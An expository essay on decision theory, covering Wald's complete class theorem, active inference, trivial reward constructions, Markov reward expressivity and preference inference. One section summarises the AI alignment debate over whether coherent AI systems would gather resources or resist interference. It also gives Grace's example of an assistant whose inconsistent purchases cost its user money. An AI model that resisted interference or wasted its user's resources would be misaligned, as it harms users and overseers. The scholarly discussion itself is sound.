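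They also warn that it isn't easy to tell whether a rule is admissible. Suppose a statistician has one noisy measurement of each of several unknown quantities, with independent normal errors of equal known size, and wants a low total squared error. With three or more quantities, the James-Stein estimator, which shrinks the measurements towards zero, does better than reporting the measurements unchanged, so that sensible-looking rule is inadmissible and the theorem doesn't cover it. The James-Stein estimator is also inadmissible, because other rules dominate it.

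### The converse

A Bayes-optimal rule is admissible if its prior gives every state a positive probability. A rule that dominated it would have lower risk in at least one state and no higher risk in any other, so its average risk under that prior would be lower, which contradicts optimality.

This argument fails if the prior gives some state zero probability. If the walker also has a heavier raincoat, with a loss of 0 on a wet day and 5 on a dry one, the lighter raincoat dominates it. But a walker who is certain of rain expects a loss of 0 from both, so the heavier one is Bayes-optimal too.

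The condition on the prior is easy to overlook. *Are calibration and rational decisions mutually exclusive* describes the admissible rules as "precisely" those that minimise Bayesian expected loss, under some weak conditions. Van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, likewise states the theorem as an "if and only if" and places no condition on the prior. But his printed definition counts a rule as inadmissible only if another is strictly better in *every* state. Under that definition, the heavier raincoat is admissible and the "if and only if" statement is correct for finite problems, but the statement is incorrect under the usual definition.

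### Only the product counts

The theorem takes the loss function as given and delivers a prior. Someone who only watches the agent isn't given the loss function, and they can't recover both from its choices. After seeing data $x$, a Bayesian agent picks the action that minimises

$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta)\, L(\theta, a).$$

The expected loss depends on the prior and the loss only through their product. If we multiply the prior probability of each state $\theta$ by any positive number $c(\theta)$, divide the losses in that state by the same number, and rescale the new prior to sum to one, all the expected losses change by a common factor and the agent makes the same choices.

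With two states, a prior of (0.5, 0.5) and losses $(L_1, L_2)$ give an expected loss of $0.5L_1 + 0.5L_2$. A prior of (0.8, 0.2) and losses $(L_1, 4L_2)$ give $0.8L_1 + 0.8L_2$, which is 1.6 times as much for every action. For example, suppose one walker thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. A second walker thinks rain is four times as likely as sunshine, but minds being wrongly dressed on a dry day four times as much as the first walker does. The two will always dress alike.

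More data doesn't make the two walkers choose differently. After a forecast of rain, the first walker puts the probability of rain at 0.80 and the second at 0.94. But the raincoat's expected loss is 80% of the umbrella's for both, so both wear the raincoat.

Financiers use this trade, as a commenter on the blog post *probability is real and value is complex* points out. Suppose an investor thinks a recession and a boom are equally likely, but values a dollar twice as much in a recession. She will pay twice as much for a claim that pays out in a recession as for one that pays out in a boom. An investor who values dollars equally in both but gives the recession a probability of 2/3 will do the same. Traders who price derivatives use probabilities like the second investor's, which they call the risk-neutral measure.

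To recover a single prior, an observer has to know that some prize is worth the same in every state. If a prize is worth the same wet or dry, a walker who would rather win it if it rains than if it stays dry thinks rain more likely. Savage's theory assumes this as an axiom, State Neutrality, and obtains a unique probability function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a problem with this axiom. Lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, so satisfying the axiom means redescribing the outcome as "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also requires the agent to have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states, including impossible ones, such as getting "lemonade in hot weather" when it is cold.

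The trade has a limit that matters for active inference. A belief about the weather can stand in for part of how much the weather matters, but it can't replace the loss function. The number $c(\theta)$ rescales a whole column of the table, so it can't remove the differences *within* a column. On a wet day the raincoat has a loss of 0 and the T-shirt has a loss of 4, and no change to the probability of rain will make those losses equal. If the losses within each column were equal, the walker would have no preferences about clothes, and every choice would be Bayes-optimal for every prior.

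### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, axiomatised by Ethan Bolker, also lets probability and value convert into each other, but without Savage's strange acts. The agent ranks propositions, such as "I take the left path", by how good it would be if they were true. Its own actions are propositions too, so it has beliefs about them. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

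Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out how far an agent's preferences fix these quantities. Let $\mu(A)$ be the probability of a proposition, $U(A)$ its utility, and $\nu(A) = \mu(A)\,U(A)$ their product. For propositions that exclude each other, both $\mu$ and $\nu$ simply add up. Bolker proved that a second pair, $\mu'$ and $\nu'$, represents the same preferences exactly when

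$$\nu' = a\nu + b\mu, \qquad \mu' = c\nu + d\mu,$$

with $ad - bc > 0$, with $c\,\nu(T) + d = 1$ for the proposition $T$ that is certain to be true, and with $c\,\nu(A) + d\,\mu(A) > 0$ for every possible proposition $A$. These conditions keep the order of preference, make the new probabilities sum to one, and keep them positive. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the new utility:

$$U' = \frac{aU + b}{cU + d}.$$

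When $c = 0$ this is the familiar freedom to choose the unit and zero point of utility, and the probabilities stay put. Otherwise the probabilities move as well. The effect is easier to see if we set $U(T) = 0$ before and after, as Broome does, so that positive utility means better than the agent's current prospects. Then $b = 0$ and $d = 1$, and

$$\mu'(A) = \mu(A)\,\bigl(1 + c\,U(A)\bigr), \qquad U'(A) = \frac{a\,U(A)}{1 + c\,U(A)}.$$

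With a positive $c$, good propositions become more probable and bad ones less so, and the utilities change to compensate.

*probability is real and value is complex* has an example with two paths and two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The agent doesn't yet know which path it will take. The last two columns use Broome's formulas with $a = 1$ and $c = 0.5$.

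| Path and world | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Left path, Right World | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path, Right World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |

Going left is worth 0.25 in the old description and 0.22 in the new one, while going right is worth −0.25 and −0.29, so the agent goes left either way. But its beliefs change. The choice of path had no bearing on the probability of Left World in the old description, whereas in the new one going left raises that probability to 0.67 and going right lowers it to 0.29, as though the agent's choice were evidence of where the city is. One commenter asked how such a correlation could arise, and the post's author agreed that it was weird but replied that it follows from the axioms.

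This conversion is much more restricted than the trade in Wald's setting, where every state could have its own $c(\theta)$. Here there is one number $c$ for everything, because Jeffrey's agent ranks the states themselves as well as its actions. For example, it has to judge whether a wet day is better than a dry one, which a walker choosing clothes never has to do.

The range of $c$ also depends on the utilities. In the example, $c$ must lie between −1 and 1 to meet the condition that $1 + cU$ is positive. Bolker assumes that every proposition can be split into finer ones, and those have to satisfy the condition too. If utility has neither an upper nor a lower bound, every nonzero $c$ violates the condition for some proposition, so the probabilities are fixed.

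The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even within these limits, two probability functions that fit the same preferences can differ on which of two propositions is more probable. Economists who think that only choices reveal beliefs find this unwelcome. James Joyce finds it proper because he thinks preferences alone shouldn't be enough to settle what someone believes, and he shows how to restore uniqueness by adding conditions on the beliefs themselves. Richard Bradley restores it by letting the agent also rank conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, I'll go left".

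The conversion never removes the utilities. The new utility rises whenever the old one does, so propositions with different utilities still have different utilities afterwards. An agent that prefers one thing to another therefore can't be redescribed as having beliefs but no preferences.

### From cost functions to prior beliefs

Friston and colleagues want to remove the preferences, or at least the cost function that expresses them. Their argument in *What is value* has roughly these steps:

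1. In ordinary optimal control, a cost function and the effects of the available actions determine an optimal policy.
2. Under this policy, each state has definite probabilities of leading to each next state. The designer gives the agent these probabilities as prior beliefs about how its states will follow one another.
3. The agent infers its current state from its observations. It then takes the action whose next observation will, on average, be least surprising given those beliefs.
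4. The agent therefore acts exactly as the optimal policy would, though it has no cost function.
5. By the complete class theorem, any admissible behaviour is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. More than one pair will do, so we may choose to put everything into the prior.

Their wording of the last step is more cautious than this outline's. They write that replacing costs with priors is "related to" the theorem, and that it resolves the duality between the two "in one sense".

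The argument first fails at step 4, before it uses the theorem. Step 4 holds when the optimal policy makes the next state certain, because only an action that is certain to lead to that state then minimises expected surprise. It can fail when the best action is a gamble. In the running example, outcome $x$ has a reward of 1 and outcome $z$ has a reward of 0. Suppose the agent can have $z$ for certain, or a gamble with a 60% chance of $z$ and a 40% chance of $x$. The gamble is optimal, so by step 2 the agent expects $z$ with probability 0.6 and $x$ with probability 0.4. By step 3 it then compares expected surprises. The gamble's is 0.67, but that of $z$ for certain is only 0.51, because $z$ is the more probable outcome, so the agent chooses the worse option. (When observations are noisy, Friston and colleagues' formula averages the logarithms slightly differently, but with symmetric noise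 the agent still chooses $z$.) An agent that minimised divergence would choose the gamble, because the gamble's probabilities match its expectations exactly.

Step 5 has another problem. Wald's prior concerns states of nature, such as the weather, that do not depend on what the agent does. The proof relies on this, because it averages the risks of all the rules with the *same* weights. The priors in step 2, however, concern the agent's own future, which depends on the rule it adopts. In a later paper, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues explicitly give the agent a prior belief that its own actions will minimise the divergence between the states it desires and those it can reach. Wald's theorem does not allow for a prior belief about the agent's own actions.

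The freedom to choose among pairs doesn't help either, because it only allows us to rescale columns. Putting everything into the prior would require making the losses within each column equal, which would make all behaviour optimal. Friston and colleagues avoid this because their agent still has a loss function, the surprise of its next observation. They replace the original loss with this one and change the probabilities to fit.

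The theorem also doesn't favour surprise over other losses. It holds for any loss function in a finite problem, and the walker's table doesn't use logarithms. Surprise is one possible loss in Wald's framework. Van Rooyen gives the case where the action is to report a probability distribution over the states, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability reported for the true state. The best report is then what the agent believes. Someone who thinks rain is 80% likely expects a loss of 0.50 from reporting 80%, and 0.69 from reporting 50%. Minimising surprise here leads the walker to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't help them stay dry.

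Finally, the theorem covers only admissible rules. This restriction doesn't matter in step 1, where the behaviour already minimises expected cost and the theorem isn't needed. We would need the theorem for behaviour that nobody had derived from a cost function, but we would first have to show that the behaviour is admissible.

### Any behaviour, any preferences

The claims in this literature have become broader. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) studies "particles", a very broad class of physical systems with a boundary between inside and outside. It concludes that particles not subject to random fluctuations comply with the principles of Bayesian decision theory, for which it cites Wald. It also concludes that such particles appear to minimise expected cost and maximise expected information gain. One might take this to mean that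 for any pair of behaviours and preferences, some prior beliefs make the behaviour optimal given the preferences.

That is false if the preferences are fixed in advance. Suppose a walker with the losses in the table always wears the fleece, even though the umbrella is available. The fleece's expected loss is 3 and the umbrella's is 1, whatever the probability of rain, so no prior makes wearing the fleece optimal. The heavier raincoat is optimal if rain is certain, but only in a tie with the lighter one. A dominated rule can at best tie for optimal, because the rule that dominates it has no higher average risk under any prior.

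*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* avoids the counterexample because it doesn't fix the preferences in advance. It defines cost as the surprisal of the particle's sensory paths, which is low for paths characteristic of that particle. If our walker characteristically wears a fleece, then fleece-wearing paths have low surprisal and hence low cost. This is consistent, but the preferences now come from the behaviour, so it doesn't show that someone who hates being cold and wet is behaving optimally when they dress badly. We can use Wald's theorem to determine whether they could be behaving optimally.

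### What the authors could reply

They could say that "state of nature" may cover anything the agent is uncertain about, including its own next move. Jeffrey's theory gives this some support, because it lets an agent have beliefs about its own actions. A change of description can then turn some, but not all, of the agent's preference for an action into an expectation of taking it. In the example, the probability of going left rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

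Friston and colleagues also answer the complaint that a designer must solve the control problem before writing down the prior. In a second formulation, the designer specifies only where the agent should end up, and the agent treats its future actions as unknowns to infer. They apply this to the mountain car problem, in which a car has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine. The car must first drive away from the goal, up the opposite slope, to gain speed. The prior specifies only that the car will finish at the parking place with zero velocity, so the agent has to find the detour by inference over 1,024 combinations of position and velocity. This is an advantage over step 2, but the prior on the final state is a preference distribution, not the kind of prior that Wald's theorem provides.

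They also claim that prior beliefs are more general than value functions, because some priors match no value function. They argue that any flow through a space of states splits into a part that follows the slope of some function and a part that circulates, and that a value function can specify only the first. Walking and handwriting both contain circular movements. The mathematics is right for an agent that always moves in the direction in which value rises fastest, but reward maximisers don't have to move that way. If an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it moves from $A$ to $B$, from $B$ to $C$ or from $C$ back to $A$, and nothing otherwise, going round in circles is optimal. The mountain car's detour also solves an ordinary optimal control problem.

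Their best reply would be to stop relying on the complete class theorem, because the exponential translation already gives them most of what they want. In the walker's problem, each combination of clothing and weather gets a preferred probability proportional to $e^{-L}$. For a walker who thinks rain and sunshine equally likely, the expected surprise is 2.05 for the umbrella, 3.05 for the raincoat or the T-shirt, and 4.05 for the fleece, the same order as their expected losses. Whatever the prior, the fleece never has the lowest expected surprise when the umbrella is available.

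But the walker still needs a separate probability of rain. Friston and colleagues' agent also has two sets of probabilities, one for what it will observe after each action and one for what its model leads it to expect. The surprise minimiser has a second distribution where the reward maximiser has a cost function.

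## Why any behaviour at all fits both descriptions

Wald's theorem covers only admissible rules because it takes the losses as given. A theorist who may choose the reward after watching the agent can always find a reward function that makes the agent's behaviour optimal. For any behaviour, there is also a prior belief that makes it unsurprising.

### Two constructions that always work

Let $h$ be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let $\pi(h)$ be the action it takes after $h$. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives the construction for rewards:

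$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Over ten steps the agent collects a reward of 10, and an agent that departs from this behaviour at any step collects at most 9. The construction for beliefs gives the agent a prior that it will act exactly as it does, so $P(a \mid h)$ is 1 for the action $\pi(h)$ and 0 for every other. The agent's actions then have zero surprise, and any other action would have infinite surprise.

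The exponential translation links the two. If $n$ actions are available after every history, exponentiating $U$ and rescaling gives

$$P_\beta(a \mid h) = \frac{e^{\beta U(h,a)}}{e^{\beta} + n - 1}.$$

With two actions and $\beta = 5$, the agent's actual choice has probability 0.993 and the alternative 0.007. As $\beta$ grows, these probabilities approach 1 and 0.

The construction needs a small change for some agents. For example, an agent that switches itself off at the third step collects a total reward of 3, while one that stays on loses one unit at that step but can keep collecting for years. Giving no reward after the first departure from $\pi$ fixes this. An agent that tosses a coin is harder to fit with a reward. A reward can make both results equally good, but it can't make tossing the coin better than always choosing heads. If the agent instead minimises divergence from a belief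 in even odds, tossing the coin is the unique best choice.

### What a claim has to rule out

Shah applies the reward construction to a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All of them maximise expected utility, so Shah calls the requirement to do so "a vacuous constraint".

We need to know the behaviour before we can write down the reward. Suppose we have watched an agent make ten choices between two actions and want to forecast the next five. There are 32 possible continuations. For each of them, some reward function assigns 1 to everything the agent has done so far and 1 to every step of that continuation. Learning that the agent maximises *some* reward therefore leaves all 32 open, and so does learning that it minimises surprise under *some* prior. Each claim can be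 correctly translated into the other, but neither helps us forecast what the agent will do.

The claim rules out some behaviour if we limit what the reward may depend on. Take an agent that holds $x$ and pays a penny to swap it for $y$, another penny to swap $y$ for $z$, and a third to swap $z$ back for $x$. It ends up with $x$ and three fewer pennies. Suppose reward depends only on the agent's final holdings, including money, and more money is better. Then no reward function makes this behaviour optimal, because refusing every swap would have left the agent with $x$ and three more pennies. The behaviour also fails to minimise expected surprise under any preference distribution over final holdings that always makes having $x$ and more money more probable than having $x$ and less.

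A reward on histories can explain the cycle, for example by giving the agent a large enough bonus for each swap made in the right order. A reward that depends only on what the agent holds at each moment can't explain it, because the average value of $x$, $y$ and $z$ over a full round is no higher than the value of the best of them. Under that reward, the agent should get the best one and stop paying.

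Such a reward sometimes describes what the agent actually wants. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where they began with less money, but nobody has cheated them, because they wanted the trip. If we count only final outcomes, the theory becomes testable, but it also classes holidays like this one as mistakes.

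Another remedy is to let the reward depend on history but fix it before looking at the data. If we announce in advance that the agent gets a bonus for swapping $x$ for $y$, $y$ for $z$ and $z$ for $x$, we predict that an agent holding $y$ will swap it for $z$, and we are wrong if it keeps $y$. Announcing a prior belief in advance also gives a prediction that can turn out wrong.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

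The usual restriction in reinforcement learning, to Markov rewards, lies between these extremes. A Markov reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the "reward hypothesis" that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines how far Markov rewards can support this hypothesis.

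Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who will maximise any reward she gives him. Alice may describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, or a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. For each form, they prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express.

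Their best example has two states and two actions. Alice wants Bob to use each action in exactly one of the states, and she doesn't mind which goes where. Write $V_{12}$ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. The proof is short if Bob's actions don't affect which state comes next. His total expected reward is then a part $A_i$ earned in the first state plus a part $B_j$ earned in the second, so

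$$V_{12} + V_{21} = A_1 + B_2 + A_2 + B_1 = V_{11} + V_{22}.$$

If the two acceptable policies are both optimal, with value $v$, the values of the two unacceptable policies also sum to $2v$. Neither can exceed $v$, so both equal $v$ and are optimal too. Requiring only that the acceptable policies beat the unacceptable ones, without being equally good, doesn't make this task achievable, because the two sums would still have to be equal. It does make some other tasks achievable. If Alice only wants to forbid using action 2 in both states, she can give Bob a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so that the forbidden policy has the lowest value.

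A preference distribution has the same limits as Markov rewards if it is a product of one factor for each state and action along a trajectory. Its surprises then add up as Markov rewards do, so the same equation applies to an agent that minimises expected surprise.

Some of the other counterexamples are weaker than they look. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that in one of them, the policies Alice wants to separate differ only in a state that Bob never reaches. Nobody watching Bob could tell those policies apart. Abel and colleagues also give the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is Bob's position. From a fixed starting square, a Markov reward can favour the four straight paths over every path that turns. It only fails to exclude policies under which Bob would change direction on squares he never visits. The task becomes a real counterexample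 if random pushes can land Bob on any square. All four directions then have to be optimal on every square, so changing direction is optimal too.

All these results depend on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* stresses that the rewards are Markov with respect to the same states Alice uses to describe her task. If the state also records Bob's last chosen direction, she can reward him for repeating it. In the two-state task, if the states alternate, she can reward him for not repeating his last action. If the state contains the whole history, the trivial construction applies again.

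Another solution is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, with enough of them, rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-state task, for example, Alice could separately count the states in which Bob uses each action and require both counts to be at least one. But Bob would then be meeting several requirements rather than maximising a single number.

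Markov rewards cannot express every task, so Abel and colleagues use linear programming to test whether a given task can be expressed. They compute how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's value is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. In polynomial time, their algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

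They ran this test on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the proportion with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The environments were tiny and the tasks arbitrary, so we can infer little from the proportions about the tasks people care about, but the results show that failures also occur outside specially built examples.

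Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know where Bob will act before she writes the reward, whereas a fixed translation between objectives is supposed to work without that knowledge.

### Simplicity and the unknown planner

We can also allow any reward but penalise complexity. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions, each after a new yes-or-no observation. A full table of its behaviour has an entry for each possible sequence of observations, which makes $2 + 4 + \dots + 1024 = 2046$ entries, so there are $2^{2046}$ possible tables. But there are fewer than $2^{101}$ descriptions of 100 bits or less. If each description picks out one behaviour, the claim that the agent maximises a reward describable in 100 bits or less rules out almost all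 of the tables. Penalising complex prior beliefs likewise allows claims about those beliefs to rule out behaviour.

This tells us that the agent has some simple reward, but not which one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses earlier work, according to which an observer who watches a fully rational agent in a wide enough range of environments can recover its reward, up to scale and an added constant. But people make systematic mistakes, so an observer also has to work out how their behaviour relates to what they want.

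Armstrong and Mindermann call this relation a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner returns $\pi$ for every reward. More data can't narrow down the reward, since the observer in this setup already has the full policy and a complete description of the environment.

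A preference for simple explanations does not remove such degenerate planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some degenerate pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.

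The second of these is the trivial reward again. In the example above, its full table has 2,046 entries. But if a simple reward produced the behaviour, a short program can generate the whole table by working out what a maximiser of that reward would do. The trivial reward is then only slightly more complex than the real one.

If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behaviour, then so does the reward $-R$ combined with a planner that flips the sign of the reward it is given and then applies $p$. The flip takes almost no extra code, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone loves or hates what they are pursuing.

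Preference distributions have the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of the rewards in the running example and exponentiating at $\beta = 1$ gives $x$, $y$ and $z$ the probabilities 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55. An agent that *maximises* expected surprise under this distribution makes the same choices as one that minimises expected surprise under the original $C$.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They also argue, but don't prove, that the pair we would consider right is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger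 for chocolate than for wine. I find the sign reversal more troubling because it doesn't depend on that conjecture.

On their account, an observer needs some assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from the observations. People must share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

### Each side's charge of tautology

Friston and colleagues argue that theories based on value functions are circular in the same way as the café example, because value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They add that it would be difficult to specify a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. Technically this is easy, because we can assign a reward of 1 to reading it, but it is hard to find a reward function that also predicts what the reader will do next.

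Their own explanation is that readers expect reading to reduce their uncertainty, and their simulation of the eye movements of someone inspecting a scene uses a prior of this kind. A reader who kept returning to a page they knew by heart would contradict this explanation. It is testable because the prior is stated in advance, and a fixed reward for reducing uncertainty would be just as testable.

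Critics make the same accusation against the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference. In Friston and colleagues' version, agents keep to a small number of states by minimising the entropy of what they sense, which under certain assumptions equals their long-run average surprise. Suppose a theorist infers an agent's model from its behaviour. If the agent spends 50% of its time in $x$, 30% in $y$ and 20% in $z$, its average surprise is 1.03 nats under a model with exactly those frequencies. Any other fixed distribution gives a higher average, because the difference is a divergence, which is positive whenever two distributions differ. The same holds for any other frequencies, so no fixed model gives an agent a lower average surprise than the one fitted to its behaviour. However, an agent that wandered evenly over all its possible states would refute the claim that its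 entropy is *low*.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers makes a similar charge against Bayesian models of the mind, a wider family than the free energy principle. Scientific American's *Are Brains Bayesian?* reports that he told a conference at New York University that such models can reproduce virtually any cognitive task if the modeller adjusts the priors and the input, so nothing can falsify them. One question in the conference announcement was whether Bayesian theories are "near-trivial due to their many degrees of freedom". A modeller who may also adjust the losses has even more freedom, since a change in the prior can offset a change in the losses.

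Joshua Tenenbaum, who spoke before Bowers, described a Bayesian program that recognises handwritten characters from many alphabets and draws new ones that human judges couldn't tell from ones drawn by people. The program could have failed, so Bowers's charge doesn't apply to it as a piece of engineering. But its success isn't evidence that brains work the same way, and Bowers pointed out that neural networks can match the results of Bayesian models.

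Both criticisms apply to the general frameworks, but not to particular models fixed before testing. Neither is a reason to favour rewards over priors, or the reverse.

### Coherent preferences and goals

The trivial reward also matters in a dispute about advanced AI, where "coherence" refers to an agent's preferences rather than to how well its observations fit a model. Preferences are coherent in this sense if they fit one another well enough for expected utility theory to describe them. The agent that pays to cycle through $x$, $y$ and $z$ may predict every swap perfectly, and so never be surprised, but its preferences are incoherent if it cares only about what it ends up with.

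Coherence arguments show what such an agent can lose. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, gives a version of the same cycle with apples, pears and quinces. The argument's conclusion is that anyone who avoids all such losses must be maximising expected utility.

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, go further and argue that a very capable system would have no such weakness that we could find. We should therefore expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser, and they consider such maximisers dangerous. Shah objects to the last step. The twitching robot is also an expected utility maximiser, but it doesn't try to gather resources or resist interference. The danger comes from systems that pursue goals, and coherence alone doesn't imply that a system has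 goals.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because a system could predict the world accurately and not use its predictions when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but says this is a fact about the people who build AI systems, so an argument that AI is dangerous has to rely on facts like this, not on a theorem. He also expects a system that explicitly represents a utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

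Grace accepts that coherence without goals is logically possible, but thinks the argument overlooks probability, because coherence can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can rationalise what it does, since coherence depends on the preferences the system actually has.

One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what cost $5 at the start, because they can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if the assistant has separate preferences for gym access, better memberships and saving money, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money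 by its own standards and has a reason to change.

Grace expects that such changes will usually make a system more goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure like twelve, and is much less likely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. A system that stops working against itself also pushes harder in whatever direction it goes. She offers these as plausible hypotheses.

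Grace's reply brings in evidence from outside the behaviour. If we can find preferences inside the system, we no longer have to rely on the trivial construction, in which we invent a reward to fit the system's actions. But she concedes that a creature that values red balls more highly on Tuesdays feels no internal pressure to change, because nothing in its preferences conflicts. Her conclusion therefore depends on the empirical assumption that AI systems start out with ordinary concerns, such as money, points or clicks. Shah says the argument needs an assumption of this sort.

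The strength of the pressure is also unknown. Grace notes that humans remain incoherent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, a system corrects itself only if it can detect the conflict, stands to lose enough to care, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. An agent that fails any of these conditions can keep paying its three pennies a round unless someone else changes it.

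## Matching a preferred distribution versus seeking the best outcome

An agent that minimises expected surprise under a fixed preference distribution $C$ ranks every lottery as a reward maximiser does. But when the agent can observe its state, active inference minimises the divergence from $C$, so whether it is equivalent to reward maximisation depends on whether minimising divergence can be reconciled with minimising expected surprise.

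### The entropy bonus

Divergence is expected surprise minus entropy. If $C$ comes from exponentiated rewards, the divergence of action $a$ is

$$D(Q_a \,\|\, C) = \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_a[r] - H(Q_a).$$

The term $\log Z$ is the same for every action. Dropping it, dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign shows that the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_a[r] + \frac{1}{\beta} H(Q_a).$$

So the agent still values reward, but it also gets a bonus for unpredictable outcomes, worth $1/\beta$ units of reward per nat of entropy. In the running example, this bonus changes the agent's choice at $\beta = 1$.

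| Action | Expected surprise | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ ($x$ for certain) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |
| $b$ (even gamble on $x$ and $y$) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| $c$ ($z$ for certain) | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |

Action $b$ gives up 0.1 of expected reward and gains an entropy bonus of 0.69, so the divergence minimiser chooses it. As $\beta$ grows, the bonus shrinks. The agent switches back to $a$ when

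$$0.1\,\beta > \ln 2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \beta > \frac{\ln 2}{0.1} \approx 6.93.$$

So the choice now depends on the inverse temperature and the scale of the rewards. At $\beta = 4$ the agent picks $b$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as raising $\beta$ to 8, and the agent then picks $a$. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, doubling every utility doesn't change the agent's choice.

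Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call the two objectives "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. In a simulation, they gave an agent a desired distribution with two humps and let it shape its own future distribution freely. Under the evidence objective the future distribution collapsed to a sharp spike at the highest point of the desired one, while under the divergence objective it reproduced both humps. They add that the two objectives coincide in the limit where the desired distribution is very sharply peaked. (Theorems that recover reward maximisation from active inference use this limit.)

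Reproducing $C$ can require an agent to accept worse outcomes than it could get. Suppose the agent in the running example can have $x$, $y$ or $z$ for certain and may choose between them at random. At $\beta = 1$ it brings the divergence to zero by taking $x$ 46% of the time, $y$ 37% and $z$ 17%. It therefore sometimes chooses $z$, the worst outcome, even though it could always choose $x$, the best.

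Millidge and colleagues see divergence minimisation as a possible explanation of probability matching in humans. When one option pays 90% of the time and another pays 10% of the time, people often choose the worse one on about 10% of trials. A reward maximiser would never do this, but they write that minimising a divergence produces precisely this pattern. However, if the only outcomes are winning and losing, it does so for only one preference distribution $C$. Someone who picks the better option 90% of the time wins with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so $C$ must give winning a probability of exactly 0.82. If $C$ gives winning a probability of 0.9 or more, the agent always picks the better option, and if $C$ gives it 0.5, the agent picks each option half the time.

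The bonus also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose $y$ comes in red or blue wrapping, chosen at random. If we list red $y$ and blue $y$ as separate outcomes, both with a reward of 0.8 because the colour doesn't matter, and exponentiate as before, $y$ in random wrapping has a divergence of 0.61 at $\beta = 1$ and $x$ has 1.10. The agent now prefers $y$ to $x$, even though listing the colours separately doesn't change the expected reward of either. A designer can prevent this by splitting the old probability of $y$ between the two colours, but then $C$ no longer follows from the rewards alone.

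### Why no reward on outcomes gives the same ranking

Adding an action $d$ that always produces $y$ shows that the divergence minimiser is not just a reward maximiser with different rewards. The divergence of $d$ at $\beta = 1$ is 0.98, so the agent ranks $b$ (0.19) above both $a$ (0.78) and $d$.

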